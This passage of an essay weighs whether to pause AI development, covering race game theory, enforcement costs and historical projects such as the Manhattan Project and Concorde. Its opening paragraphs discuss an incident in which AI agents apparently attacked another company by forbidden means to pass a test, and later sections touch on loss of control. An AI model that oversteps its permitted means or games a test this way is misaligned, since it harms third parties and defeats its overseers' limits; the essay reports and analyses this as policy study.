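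Other critics object to how people describe the attack. In July the security professor Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the agent hadn't gone rogue, because it did what it was asked to do and cheated. But the agents were instructed to use only the specified weakness, so they pursued their assigned goal by forbidden means. In *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) criticizes a popular retelling that spoke of "secret AI civilizations". He quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who also calls that account misleading but accepts that the agents did unexpectedly bad things and that testing needs much better containment.

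*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that talk of rogue agents draws attention away from what OpenAI's managers decided. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating, and calling the agents rogue could give the company a defence. The paper may well be right about who is to blame, but a badly run company can still build a dangerous system. The agents attacked another company because doing so might help them get a passing score. They didn't need a wish to dominate anyone, the trait Pinker thinks engineers can leave out.

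How much the attack should change someone's estimate of disaster depends on how much more likely they think such an attack is in a world heading for disaster than in a safe one. If they start at 10% and think it is three times as likely, the odds of disaster rise from 1:9 to 3:9, or 25%. Someone who thinks careless companies would produce incidents like this equally often in either world has no reason to change their estimate, and many of the sceptics seem to be in that position.

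### What extra time would buy

Amodei's case for slowing down now rather than in 2023 depends on what researchers can learn from the models they have. He compares safety work on the models of 2023, which couldn't significantly deceive or cheat, to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. With today's models, he believes, an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. The Hugging Face investigation gives him some support. In six days with the transcripts, Cotra found she had been very wrong about five important features of the attack. But the investigators found that they couldn't have done the work in that time without AI to read for them, so researchers who study stronger models may increasingly depend on models they can't yet trust.

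A delay of a year or two is too short if much of the research has to happen in sequence. Soares made this argument in 2022, distinguishing work that many people can share from work in which each result determines the next question. If half of a ten-year programme is sequential, unlimited extra staff could reduce the other half to almost nothing, but the programme would still take five years. On this view, extra time helps more than extra money, and a short pause is better than none but shouldn't give anyone much confidence. *Stop AI now* makes a similar complaint about a US-only pause, which would expire after a few months or years: "We don’t even know what we need to figure out."

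AI systems that worked on alignment could shorten the sequential part by thinking faster than people do. But people would still have to decide whether to trust the solution, and they would check it at human speed.

Meanwhile the time available is shrinking. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

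If development goes twice as fast, abilities that were two years away arrive in one, and safety researchers working at their old speed get half as much done before then. If their work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the rate Bostrom uses, a 20% risk would fall to 18% instead of 16.2%. They would get just as much done if AI sped up safety research equally, but METR's estimate concerns tasks with a clear measure of success, which the hardest alignment questions lack. Faster development also makes each month of restraint more valuable, because a six-month pause now holds back as much progress as a year-long pause would have before.

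After METR's report, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI development. Mowshowitz thinks the chance that this will happen in 2027 is somewhat below 50%. He also thinks many forecasters reacted late, since the AI companies had been describing the faster pace for months. He has seen no plan that would make a superintelligence built in 2027 likely to go well, but he also warns against plans that would fail if superintelligence takes longer.

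### Deaths, unused chips and enforcement

The most direct harm from a pause would be deaths that earlier treatments could have prevented. Bostrom's break-even condition weighs this loss of life against the fall in risk. If treatments from a superintelligence could prevent half of the world's 62 million yearly deaths once they reached patients, a two-year pause would lead to about 62 million extra deaths.

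A pause could also make later progress more abrupt. If companies stop training larger models while chips keep improving, the first model after the pause can use several years of hardware improvements at once. Researchers would skip the intermediate models that Amodei hopes to learn from. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, the same budget will buy 2.8 times as much after a three-year pause. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- or fivefold each year, so this jump equals only about eight or nine months of ordinary growth. The jump would be much larger if companies kept building data centres at full speed during the pause. A pause that also limited construction, or that ended in stages, would remove most of the problem. Amodei's proposal largely avoids the problem because developers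 would keep training models.

If only some developers stop, less careful ones may overtake them, as Alexander and Decker warn. *Stop AI now* lists three things that determine how quickly China would catch up during an American pause: how hard it is racing, how far behind it is, and how much it relies on copying American companies. If a rival were eight months behind and progressed at half speed without a leader to copy, the leader could pause for about 16 months before the rival caught up. But nobody outside China knows well how far behind it is or how much it would slow down without American companies to copy.

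A worldwide pause would avoid this problem but require much heavier enforcement. Training a leading model now takes an enormous number of specialised chips, which are fairly easy to find, but better methods reduce the number needed. If they halved it every year, a model that needed 8,000 chips at the start of a pause would need about eight after ten years. Governments would then have to inspect small offices as well as giant data centres, or restrict research on better methods, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose. Some opponents fear that a body powerful enough to do this everywhere could become a permanent tyranny, which they consider a catastrophe comparable to extinction. Supporters reply that states already control nuclear material and dangerous pathogens without a world government. This reply is convincing for a short pause, when inspectors could concentrate on large sites, but less so for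 one that lasts decades.

### A pause that never ends

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett (2023) estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date but not necessarily forever. The LessWrong user wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, goes further and expects that development would never restart after a pause begun now. In wolajacy's view, only steadily improving chips and rapidly growing investment drive AI forward, and investors are easily frightened. A pause would therefore probably bring an "AI winter", a long period with little investment. Because wolajacy thinks never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, the post concludes that now may be the best time to go ahead.

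Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, finds the fear of a permanent stop hard to understand. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) compares people who hold it to a burning man who won't let anyone put out the fire in case he can never get warm again. She argues that if superintelligence would be so good, people won't forget about it, and "forever is a long time". She thinks people with this fear must believe that today's society is far more capable of acting than any later one. She also thinks regulating too little is vastly more dangerous than regulating too much.

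Even if wolajacy is right about investors, that shows only that a pause could be long. Chips would keep improving during the pause. If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two years, it would be about a thousand times greater after 20 years. A project that now costs a trillion dollars would then cost about a billion, and many more companies and governments could afford to restart it.

Still, a small chance of never restarting can outweigh a real gain in safety. Say that launching now carries a risk p, that a pause would cut this risk in half, and that there is a chance q that the pause never ends. If a safe superintelligence is worth 1 and a permanent stop is worth v, pausing is better when

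q < (p/2) / (1 − p/2 − v)

This ignores any loss from superintelligence arriving later. The table shows how high the chance of never restarting development can be before a pause stops being the better choice.

| Risk of launching now | Permanent stop is worth nothing | Permanent stop is worth half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 11% | 25% |
| 50% | 33% | Any chance below 100% |

Someone who shares Irving's estimate of the risk should therefore accept a pause even if it has a substantial chance of becoming permanent, while someone who puts the risk at 5% should accept a pause only if they are nearly certain it will end. An expiry date would help to reassure the second person, but the pause may then end before the safety research is finished.

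The two sides may also mean different things by "never". On the impersonal view, a 40-year pause is a negligible part of the future, and Grace's reply is strong as long as someone eventually restarts the work. But a 60-year-old woman who hopes superintelligence will cure her would probably die before the pause ended, so for her it would be the same as never building it.

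## Whether racing serves the racer's own interest

A government that refuses to pause because its rival won't is assuming that racing at least serves its own country. Whether it does depends on how the government values victory, defeat and disaster. Modest changes in those values turn the race into a different game, in which holding back may be the best move.

### How the payoffs decide what kind of game it is

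Suppose two equally strong states each choose between racing to build superintelligence and holding back. Winning safely is worth 1, losing to a rival that builds safely is worth −2, and mutual restraint is worth 0. If anyone loses control of a superintelligence, both states get −D. The chance of that is 10% if one state builds alone and 20% if both race, since two racers take less care than one. When both race, each wins half of the remaining cases. The expected values for one state are:

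| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0 | −1.8 − 0.1D |
| State races | 0.9 − 0.1D | −0.4 − 0.2D |

If the rival holds back, racing is better than restraint when D is below 9 (0.9 − 0.1D > 0). If the rival races, racing is better when D is below 14.

When D is below 9, racing is therefore the best choice whatever the other side does. With D at 5, for example, a state that races gets 0.4 instead of 0 against a restrained rival, and −1.4 instead of −2.3 against a racing one. Both states race and get −1.4, although both would get 0 if neither raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma from the earlier example.

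When D is between 9 and 14, each state does best by copying the other. For example, when D is 12 and the rival holds back, a state gets −0.3 from racing and 0 from restraint. If the rival races, the state gets −2.8 from racing, slightly better than the −3.0 it gets from restraint. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable once each side expects them.

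When D, the harm from extinction, is above 14, restraint is best whatever the rival does, and the game is a harmony game. A D of 14 is only seven times as bad as losing to the rival, so on these numbers a government that thinks extinction is worse than that should hold back even if it has to do so alone.

That last result depends on how much danger the second racer adds. If the risk were 20% whether one state raced or both did, a state facing a racing rival would do better to race, however bad the disaster, because holding back would not reduce the risk. It would still prefer mutual restraint to racing alone if D were greater than 4.

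According to the LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the usual case for racing, including Aschenbrenner's, has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. How fast companies and governments are moving doesn't show whether they are in one. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares them to chess champions who really are playing fierce chess, but mistakenly, because all the prizes at the event are for checkers. She also compares them to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Grace thinks it matters whether the incentives reward speed, because people use the race to justify endangering others and to dismiss attempts at coordination, and both arguments depend on those incentives. Two states with D at 12 might race only because each expects the other to.

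### More rivals and better information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the foundational model of such a race, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds first. If the winner's safety is 0.7, it succeeds 70% of the time and causes a disaster the other 30%. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At the maximum enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

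If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, n teams all choose the same safety level, μ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1. If everyone knows everything, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70% of the time. With μ at 1, the overall chances of disaster are:

| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows capabilities | Everybody knows capabilities |
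|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 67% |

Adding teams makes disaster more likely here because each team is less likely to win. A team's carelessness matters only if it wins, so each team has less to lose by taking risks. Information about rivals also increases the danger, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, but only where skill matters much more than skipping precautions, because the winner is then probably a strong team that doesn't need to take risks.

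Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that teams could merge or build trust. Their finding that knowing capabilities can raise the risk is harder to act on, because a state can't check whether a rival is holding back without learning something about its capabilities. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. In the model, a government that fears extinction far more than second place is a team with low enmity, which makes the danger much smaller. With two teams, μ at 1 and an enmity of 0.1, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows the teams' capabilities and about 10% if everybody does.

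### Dangers that the winner shares

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions used to justify an American race to superintelligence make racing a bad idea. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. If these hold, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence, since the winner might be able to disable China's nuclear weapons. China could steal the technology, which would erase the American lead, or attack the data centres and chip factories, which could start a war.

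The United States could avoid this only if China didn't understand what was coming, couldn't detect the American project, or expected to win. If China didn't understand, the United States would have nobody to race. Hiding such a large project would be very hard. And China would expect to win only if the race were close, which would leave the United States no lead to use for safety work.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that a system able to overwhelm every army would be a mortal danger to its makers if it escaped their control. A decisive lead would also probably require very rapid improvement, because rivals could otherwise keep up, and rapid improvement leaves the least time to learn how to control the system. This argument is probably the hardest for advocates of racing to answer, because anyone who expects superintelligence to give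 a decisive advantage can't treat the danger as small. Even a controlled superintelligence would give a few people the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so an American victory could end American democracy.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting game with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. This is a trust dilemma, and a state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. They also give a less encouraging example, in which the United States puts the chance of losing control at 10% if it builds. It believes that if it doesn't build, there is a 20% chance that China will, with equally bad results, so it builds. It would hold back only if an agreement brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, which means it would have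 to be more than 90% sure of Chinese restraint.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reach a similar conclusion without a formal model. They argue that a country that races could lose, provoke a war, or lose control of what it builds. War becomes more likely partly because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides may expect to win. Fear of a disabling first strike could also make states quick to attack, even if the fear were unfounded. But Rendall and colleagues doubt that either power would attack the other's data centres soon, since both have nuclear weapons and many politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would become much more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

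The danger of war weakens the case for racing more when the rival is restrained than when it is already racing. Suppose that any race, by one state or both, adds a 5% chance of a war as bad as losing control. In the example of the two equal states, racing against a restrained rival then stops being worthwhile once D passes 5.7, instead of 9. Against a rival that is already racing, the limit falls only from 14 to about 13, because much of the danger of war already exists.

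Rendall and colleagues recommend doing safety research, both alone and with China, and sharing the results, since no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. But making superintelligence safer could also encourage racing. If better methods halved the risks to 5% and 10%, a state with any D below 19 would do best to race whatever its rival did. Two states with D at 15 would both have held back before, but would now both race and accept a 10% risk. Sharing safety research is therefore safer alongside an agreement than as a substitute for one.

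In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) identify four assumptions behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give its holder a decisive advantage, that national security depends on who gets that advantage, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. They start from a prisoner's dilemma and change its payoffs in three steps.

| Step | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
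|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Count the catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The catastrophic risks include war, misuse of an obedient system and a gradual transfer of power to machines, so solving alignment wouldn't remove them all. But after two of the changes, racing is still as good as restraint against a restrained rival and better against a racing one. Only the last change produces a trust dilemma, and it assumes that cooperation would work fairly well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count the catastrophic risks only when both sides race, though a state that builds alone can also lose control. Their case would have been stronger if they had lowered the value of racing alone to account for this, because restraint would then have been the better response to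 restraint even without the last change.

They take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race whatever happens. They consider such certainty unrealistic, because a state's own choice affects what its rival does.

### When a moratorium would serve both states

Roussel and colleagues use the 15% risk of catastrophe described earlier, and ask how bad the catastrophe must be before pausing serves a state's own interest. The answer depends on the gap in strength between the states, the size of the winner's advantage, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence. Their formulas give these thresholds for two equal states, with catastrophe measured against the value of a safe win:

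| Conditions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | Above 1.6 | Above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | Above 0.8 | Above 2.2 |
| Smaller prize, low uncertainty | Above 0.8 | Above 5.9 |

More uncertainty lowers the thresholds because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call the range below the first threshold Preemption, where both states race. They call the range between the thresholds Trust and the range above the second Safe Harmony.

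Unequal states can also end up in a fourth world, Subversion. Suppose the winner takes all, uncertainty is low, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both sides made the same choice. If catastrophe is three times as bad as victory is good, the leader does best to pause and the laggard does best to race, whatever the other does. The leader can be careful because it finishes first about 62% of the time even when it pauses and the laggard races, while the laggard has little hope of winning unless it takes risks. This complicates the American argument that a lead makes restraint possible, because the same lead can make a rival more reckless.

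A pause in this model is also more attractive than many real ones would be. The states that pause keep developing with perfect safety, and one of them eventually wins. Even a state that pauses alone against an equal rival finishes first 18% of the time. If perfect safety took decades, or proved impossible, a pause would be worth less to each state than it is in the model.

*The Selfish Moratorium*, a plainer account of the same work from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, stresses that loss of control harms the developer as well as the rival, whereas a missile mainly harms its target. RAND, an American research organisation, has published its own game-theory models. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, accounts for the money states earn along the way and their beliefs about costs and timing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path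 to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding existential and systemic risks that build up over time to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

### Whether anyone could win decisively

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an article for the website Lawfare, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the race has no finish line. The space race ended when Americans landed on the Moon, but AI capabilities keep accumulating. A country could turn a temporary lead into a permanent victory only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson think politicians who mean this by "winning" should say so.

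They also think leads disappear quickly because knowledge leaks. Besides how quickly DeepSeek followed OpenAI's reasoning model with its own, they cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. They acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted decades, because these depend on factories and manufacturing skill that are hard to copy. AI may fall in between, since its methods spread easily but run on chips that don't.

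Recursive self-improvement is the most plausible route to a lasting lead. Arbel and Tokson expect it to yield diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the eventual limits. The speed-up METR estimated at Anthropic is some evidence against diminishing returns so far, but it doesn't show that one developer can outpace the others, because they can use AI to speed up their research too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that advanced AI could overwhelm a country that has only today's technology and still give no decisive advantage over a rival one step behind. A state that fell further behind could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that even vast superiority doesn't always let a country impose its will at an acceptable cost. The United States failed to do so in Vietnam and Afghanistan, and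 outsiders have never established lasting contact with the islanders of North Sentinel, who have Stone Age technology. The island is a weak comparison, as Mateusz partly concedes, because nobody has much to gain by subduing it.

A smaller advantage gives states less reason to race. In the example of the two equal states, halving the stakes to 0.5 for winning and −1 for losing also halves the thresholds, to 4.5 and 7. But the danger need not shrink in proportion. Mateusz notes that an AI system might be able to devastate civilisation without being able to reliably deliver victory to the country that built it.

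### What China is aiming for

The evidence that China is racing for superintelligence is thin. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues found that China's public statements and behaviour do not clearly suggest it is trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the picture of China as a racer is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. Mateusz found in early 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party had stated no clear view on seeking a decisive advantage through AI, and seemed mostly interested in particular applications. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a crash programme to build AGI, but the journalist Garrison Lovely noticed that its report cited no evidence that the Chinese government wanted a decisive advantage.

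Most of this evidence is the absence of a Chinese superintelligence programme from public sources, and a secret programme would leave few public traces. China's limited supply of advanced chips could also make a government that wanted to race look uninterested. Some evidence does suggest Chinese interest. Alibaba has its roadmap to superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about the subject. But Alibaba's roadmap doesn't show what the state plans to do, and the mass copying of Anthropic's models shows only that Chinese companies want to keep up. American behaviour has been inconsistent as well, since a government fully committed to winning would probably not have allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China.

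China's intentions matter most in a trust dilemma, where each state should do what it expects the other to do. If China is holding back, an American crash programme could lead it to start racing. Arbel and Tokson describe how each side's defensive investment looks aggressive to the other, which invests more in response. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, an American government would want to race even if it were certain that China wasn't. It would have less reason to hurry, though, since a state with no close rival can build more slowly and carefully.

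### How much verification restraint needs

In a trust dilemma, a state should hold back if its rival is likely enough to be doing the same, even if it can't be certain. How high that likelihood must be depends on the payoffs.

| Payoffs | Confidence needed in the rival's restraint |
|---|---|
| Two equal states, D = 10 | 80% |
| Two equal states, D = 12 | 40% |
| Two equal states, D = 13 | 20% |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs | 33% |
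| Katzke and Futerman's payoffs | 11% |

Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect. That holds for only some of these payoffs, and their own example of the 10% and 20% risks required more than 90%.

Inspection can also protect restraint in a prisoner's dilemma, if each side can respond before the other finishes. With D at 5, a state that races secretly gets 0.4 if nobody notices. If its rival notices in time to join the race on equal terms, both get −1.4. Cheating is a losing choice once the chance of detection exceeds about 22%. The games above leave this out because each state chooses only once.

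Arms control often fails because inspections either reveal too little to prove compliance or so much that they endanger the country inspected. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe find that agreements work best when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and plays little part in the wider economy. Drawing on their work, Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and nobody would yet depend on its product.

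That was easier to believe in 2024. The companies now trying to build superintelligence sell general models to millions of customers and use the same models to speed up their own research. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but would struggle to tell a new commercial model from the next step towards superintelligence. Limits on all large training runs would be easier to check, but would also restrict useful products. Better algorithms would make control harder over time, as they would in any long pause. Katzke and Futerman accept that spreading training across many sites would also make control harder.

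Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that rival states rely on threats instead of trust, with each ready to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, with missiles. This would make racing alone much less attractive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it might buy time, but they worry that cyberattacks could fail against well-defended data centres, which would leave only the missiles. A government might also bomb a data centre because it misjudged what was inside. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on surviving whatever happens, for instance by developing ways to counter an adversary's military AI, rather than on winning the race or slowing it.

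### What leaders believe about the risk

States act on what their leaders believe, so self-interest can lead them to restraint only if those leaders take loss of control seriously. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly do. They cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November, and the safety institutes that followed. But Arbel and Tokson note that President Trump rescinded Biden's order as one of his first acts in office. *The Selfish Moratorium* concedes that, judging by investment and rhetoric, the major powers still seem to think the benefits of racing outweigh the dangers.

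American leaders have publicly argued for racing. Arbel and Tokson quote Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", though he was talking about military AI in general, not superintelligence. Vice President Vance has warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" These public statements may not match the leaders' private beliefs, and there is even less evidence about what Chinese leaders think of the risk.

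A leader can care a lot about extinction and still race if he thinks it is unlikely. If he puts the chance of losing control at 1% when one state builds and 2% when both race, the thresholds of 9 and 14 rise to 99 and 149. He would then race whatever his rival did, unless he thought extinction was about a hundred times as bad as victory was good. Elections may push him further towards racing if the gains would come during his term and the disaster after it.

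Rivals with different beliefs about the risks can also face different incentives. If D is 12 for both countries, but the United States believes the risks are 1% and 2% while China believes they are 10% and 20%, the United States will race whatever China does, and China will do best to match the American choice. Inspections could still make an agreement hold, but only if China had a more than 54% chance of detecting American cheating in time.

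## What earlier technology races show about stopping

During the Second World War and again around 1960, American leaders built nuclear weapons to keep up with enemy programmes that turned out to be far smaller than they had feared, and they kept building after they learned the truth. Such cases suggest that large projects continue after the reasons for them have gone. The American supersonic airliner is evidence against this, and against the stronger claim that nobody ever gives up a valuable technology. Congress ended it in 1971, after the government had spent close to $1 billion, while Britain and France went on paying for Concorde.

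### The atomic bomb after Germany dropped out

The United States set out to build an atomic bomb because its scientists feared that Germany would get one first. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that German atomic bombs might be falling in 1943. He had seen no intelligence on the German programme and assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew (Wellerstein, 2015, *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*). They did, but at about the same time they decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare, and kept to modest research on reactors. President Roosevelt approved full-scale factories that December, and the project cost more than $2 billion in the end, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. By mid-1944 it was costing $100 million a month (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*), and nobody yet knew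 whether the factories would deliver in time.

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic bomb programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that he couldn't accept this as final while definite possibilities remained. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told congressmen that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was describing that race to them in the past tense. In November Samuel Goudsmit, whose team followed the Allied armies and searched German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and wasn't likely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves remained unconvinced until the following spring. His caution was sensible at first, since a hidden project would also have produced no evidence. But Wellerstein adds that the uncertainty was convenient for Groves,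 because the fear of a German bomb could justify almost anything.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined to deter Hitler. In March 1944 he was shocked to hear Groves remark over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Once he knew that Germany had given up its bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. *Rotblat Account* lists the reasons his colleagues gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove right. Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that most scientists had no scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

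Several of those who stayed later struggled to explain why. In the documentary *Day After Trinity* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), the physicist Robert Wilson says he can't understand why he didn't walk away when Germany surrendered, except that leaving "simply was not in the air". Frank Oppenheimer, the laboratory director's brother, recalls that "nobody slowed up one little bit". The laboratory had moved to a six-day week shortly after the news that the German effort had failed. Richard Feynman told the BBC in 1981, "I simply didn't think, okay?" (Makhijani 2025, *The nuclear era started 80 years ago*).

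Wilson did organise a meeting on whether to go on, and between 30 and 50 people came. Robert Oppenheimer argued that the world ought to know about the bomb before it set up the United Nations. This gave the scientists a new reason to continue, and they all went back to work. The people who recalled this decades later knew what had happened at Hiroshima, and their accounts may make the scientists sound more thoughtless than they were. Security officers had also forbidden Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving, so his colleagues had no example to consider.

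The government's reasons for building the bomb had never been quite the same as the scientists'. *"Always" the target?* (Makhijani, 1995) reports that as early as May 1943, senior officials favoured dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet, because they thought the Germans would learn more than the Japanese from a bomb that failed to explode. Japan was still fighting in 1945, so officials had a military reason to finish. They also had a political reason, as James Byrnes, who ran the war economy, warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that if the project failed, it would face "relentless investigation and criticism".

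Only the president could realistically have stopped the project. Stopping when Goudsmit reported would have saved $900 million, or nine months of spending at $100 million a month. But Roosevelt and then Truman wanted a weapon that might end the war, and they were close to having one. The case is therefore better evidence of momentum among the scientists than in the government, since most of the scientists stayed after losing their original reason for the work.

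### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. In 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop predicted that the Soviets would have 500 such missiles by 1960 and the United States would have 30. Official estimates also put the Soviet number in the hundreds within a few years, and the highest came from the Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own. The estimates depended mostly on how many missiles Soviet factories were capable of producing.

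American spy planes found hardly any missile sites in the Soviet Union between 1956 and 1960. But they had photographed only part of the country, so anyone who believed the Soviets were ahead in missiles could suppose that the missiles were somewhere else. President Eisenhower doubted that this "missile gap" existed but wouldn't reveal the flights, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960.

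In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters there was no missile gap, and the White House disowned the remark. The next month Kennedy asked Congress for about $2 billion more for defence than Eisenhower had planned, partly to double capacity for producing Minuteman missiles. By September, satellite photographs had lowered the official estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably about four, and the United States already had dozens.

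Kennedy and Congress could have cut the programme at that point, but the country went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. There was a respectable case for some of them, because missiles in underground silos could survive a surprise attack and so deter one, but the number is harder to defend. In *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), the journalist David Halberstam writes that McNamara agreed with White House advisers that far fewer would do, but said 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress "without getting murdered". The false belief had created a political demand for missiles that continued after the belief was gone.

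### Concorde and its American rival

Britain and France agreed by treaty in November 1962 to build a supersonic airliner together, at an estimated cost of £150 million to £170 million. The treaty had no clause that let either country withdraw. The British had wanted firm terms because they feared that France would pull out, but two years later a new British government, short of money, wanted to leave. Its lawyers warned that France could sue for heavy damages at the International Court of Justice, and in January 1965 the government agreed to carry on.

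A government pays damages for leaving a joint project only if it leaves, so they are not a sunk cost. Suppose that finishing an airliner will cost another £100 million and bring in £40 million. A government that can leave without paying should leave, since finishing loses £60 million. If leaving would cost it £80 million in damages, it should finish. A treaty that imposes such damages can therefore make it rational for each partner to continue a project that neither would start today.

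The treaty explains the decision of 1965 better than the later ones, because two governments that both wanted to stop could have released each other. By 1974 both had good reason to stop. The American airlines Pan Am and TWA had dropped their options to buy Concorde, the United States had banned civil supersonic flights over land, and the price of oil had soared. Tony Benn, the responsible British minister, told Parliament that the governments would not recover their development spending, which was heading past £1 billion. He also represented a constituency in Bristol, where thousands of people worked on the aircraft. That summer the two governments settled on 16 production aircraft, and only their own national airlines bought any. Jobs and national prestige seem to have mattered more by then than the treaty, which fits Gwern's view that the motives were political.

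In 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would develop a supersonic airliner larger and faster than Concorde, with the government paying most of the development cost. Evidence against the programme built up through the decade. When the government tested sonic booms over Oklahoma City for six months in 1964, about a quarter of the residents said they couldn't learn to live with them. In 1969 a panel under the physicist Richard Garwin advised President Nixon to end the programme. Nixon backed it anyway, and so did the unions and Boeing, which was building the plane. But Congress had to approve new money every year, and in March 1971 the House voted against funding it by 215 to 204 and the Senate by 51 to 46. When the House tried to revive the programme in May, Boeing said restarting would cost at least another $500 million, and the Senate refused to fund it.

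Past spending and thousands of jobs in Seattle weren't enough to save the American supersonic airliner, though the votes were close. Its opponents had some advantages that Concorde's lacked. The United States had no treaty obligation to continue, no prototype had flown, and opponents had a chance to win a vote every year. Boeing could have continued with its own money but chose not to.

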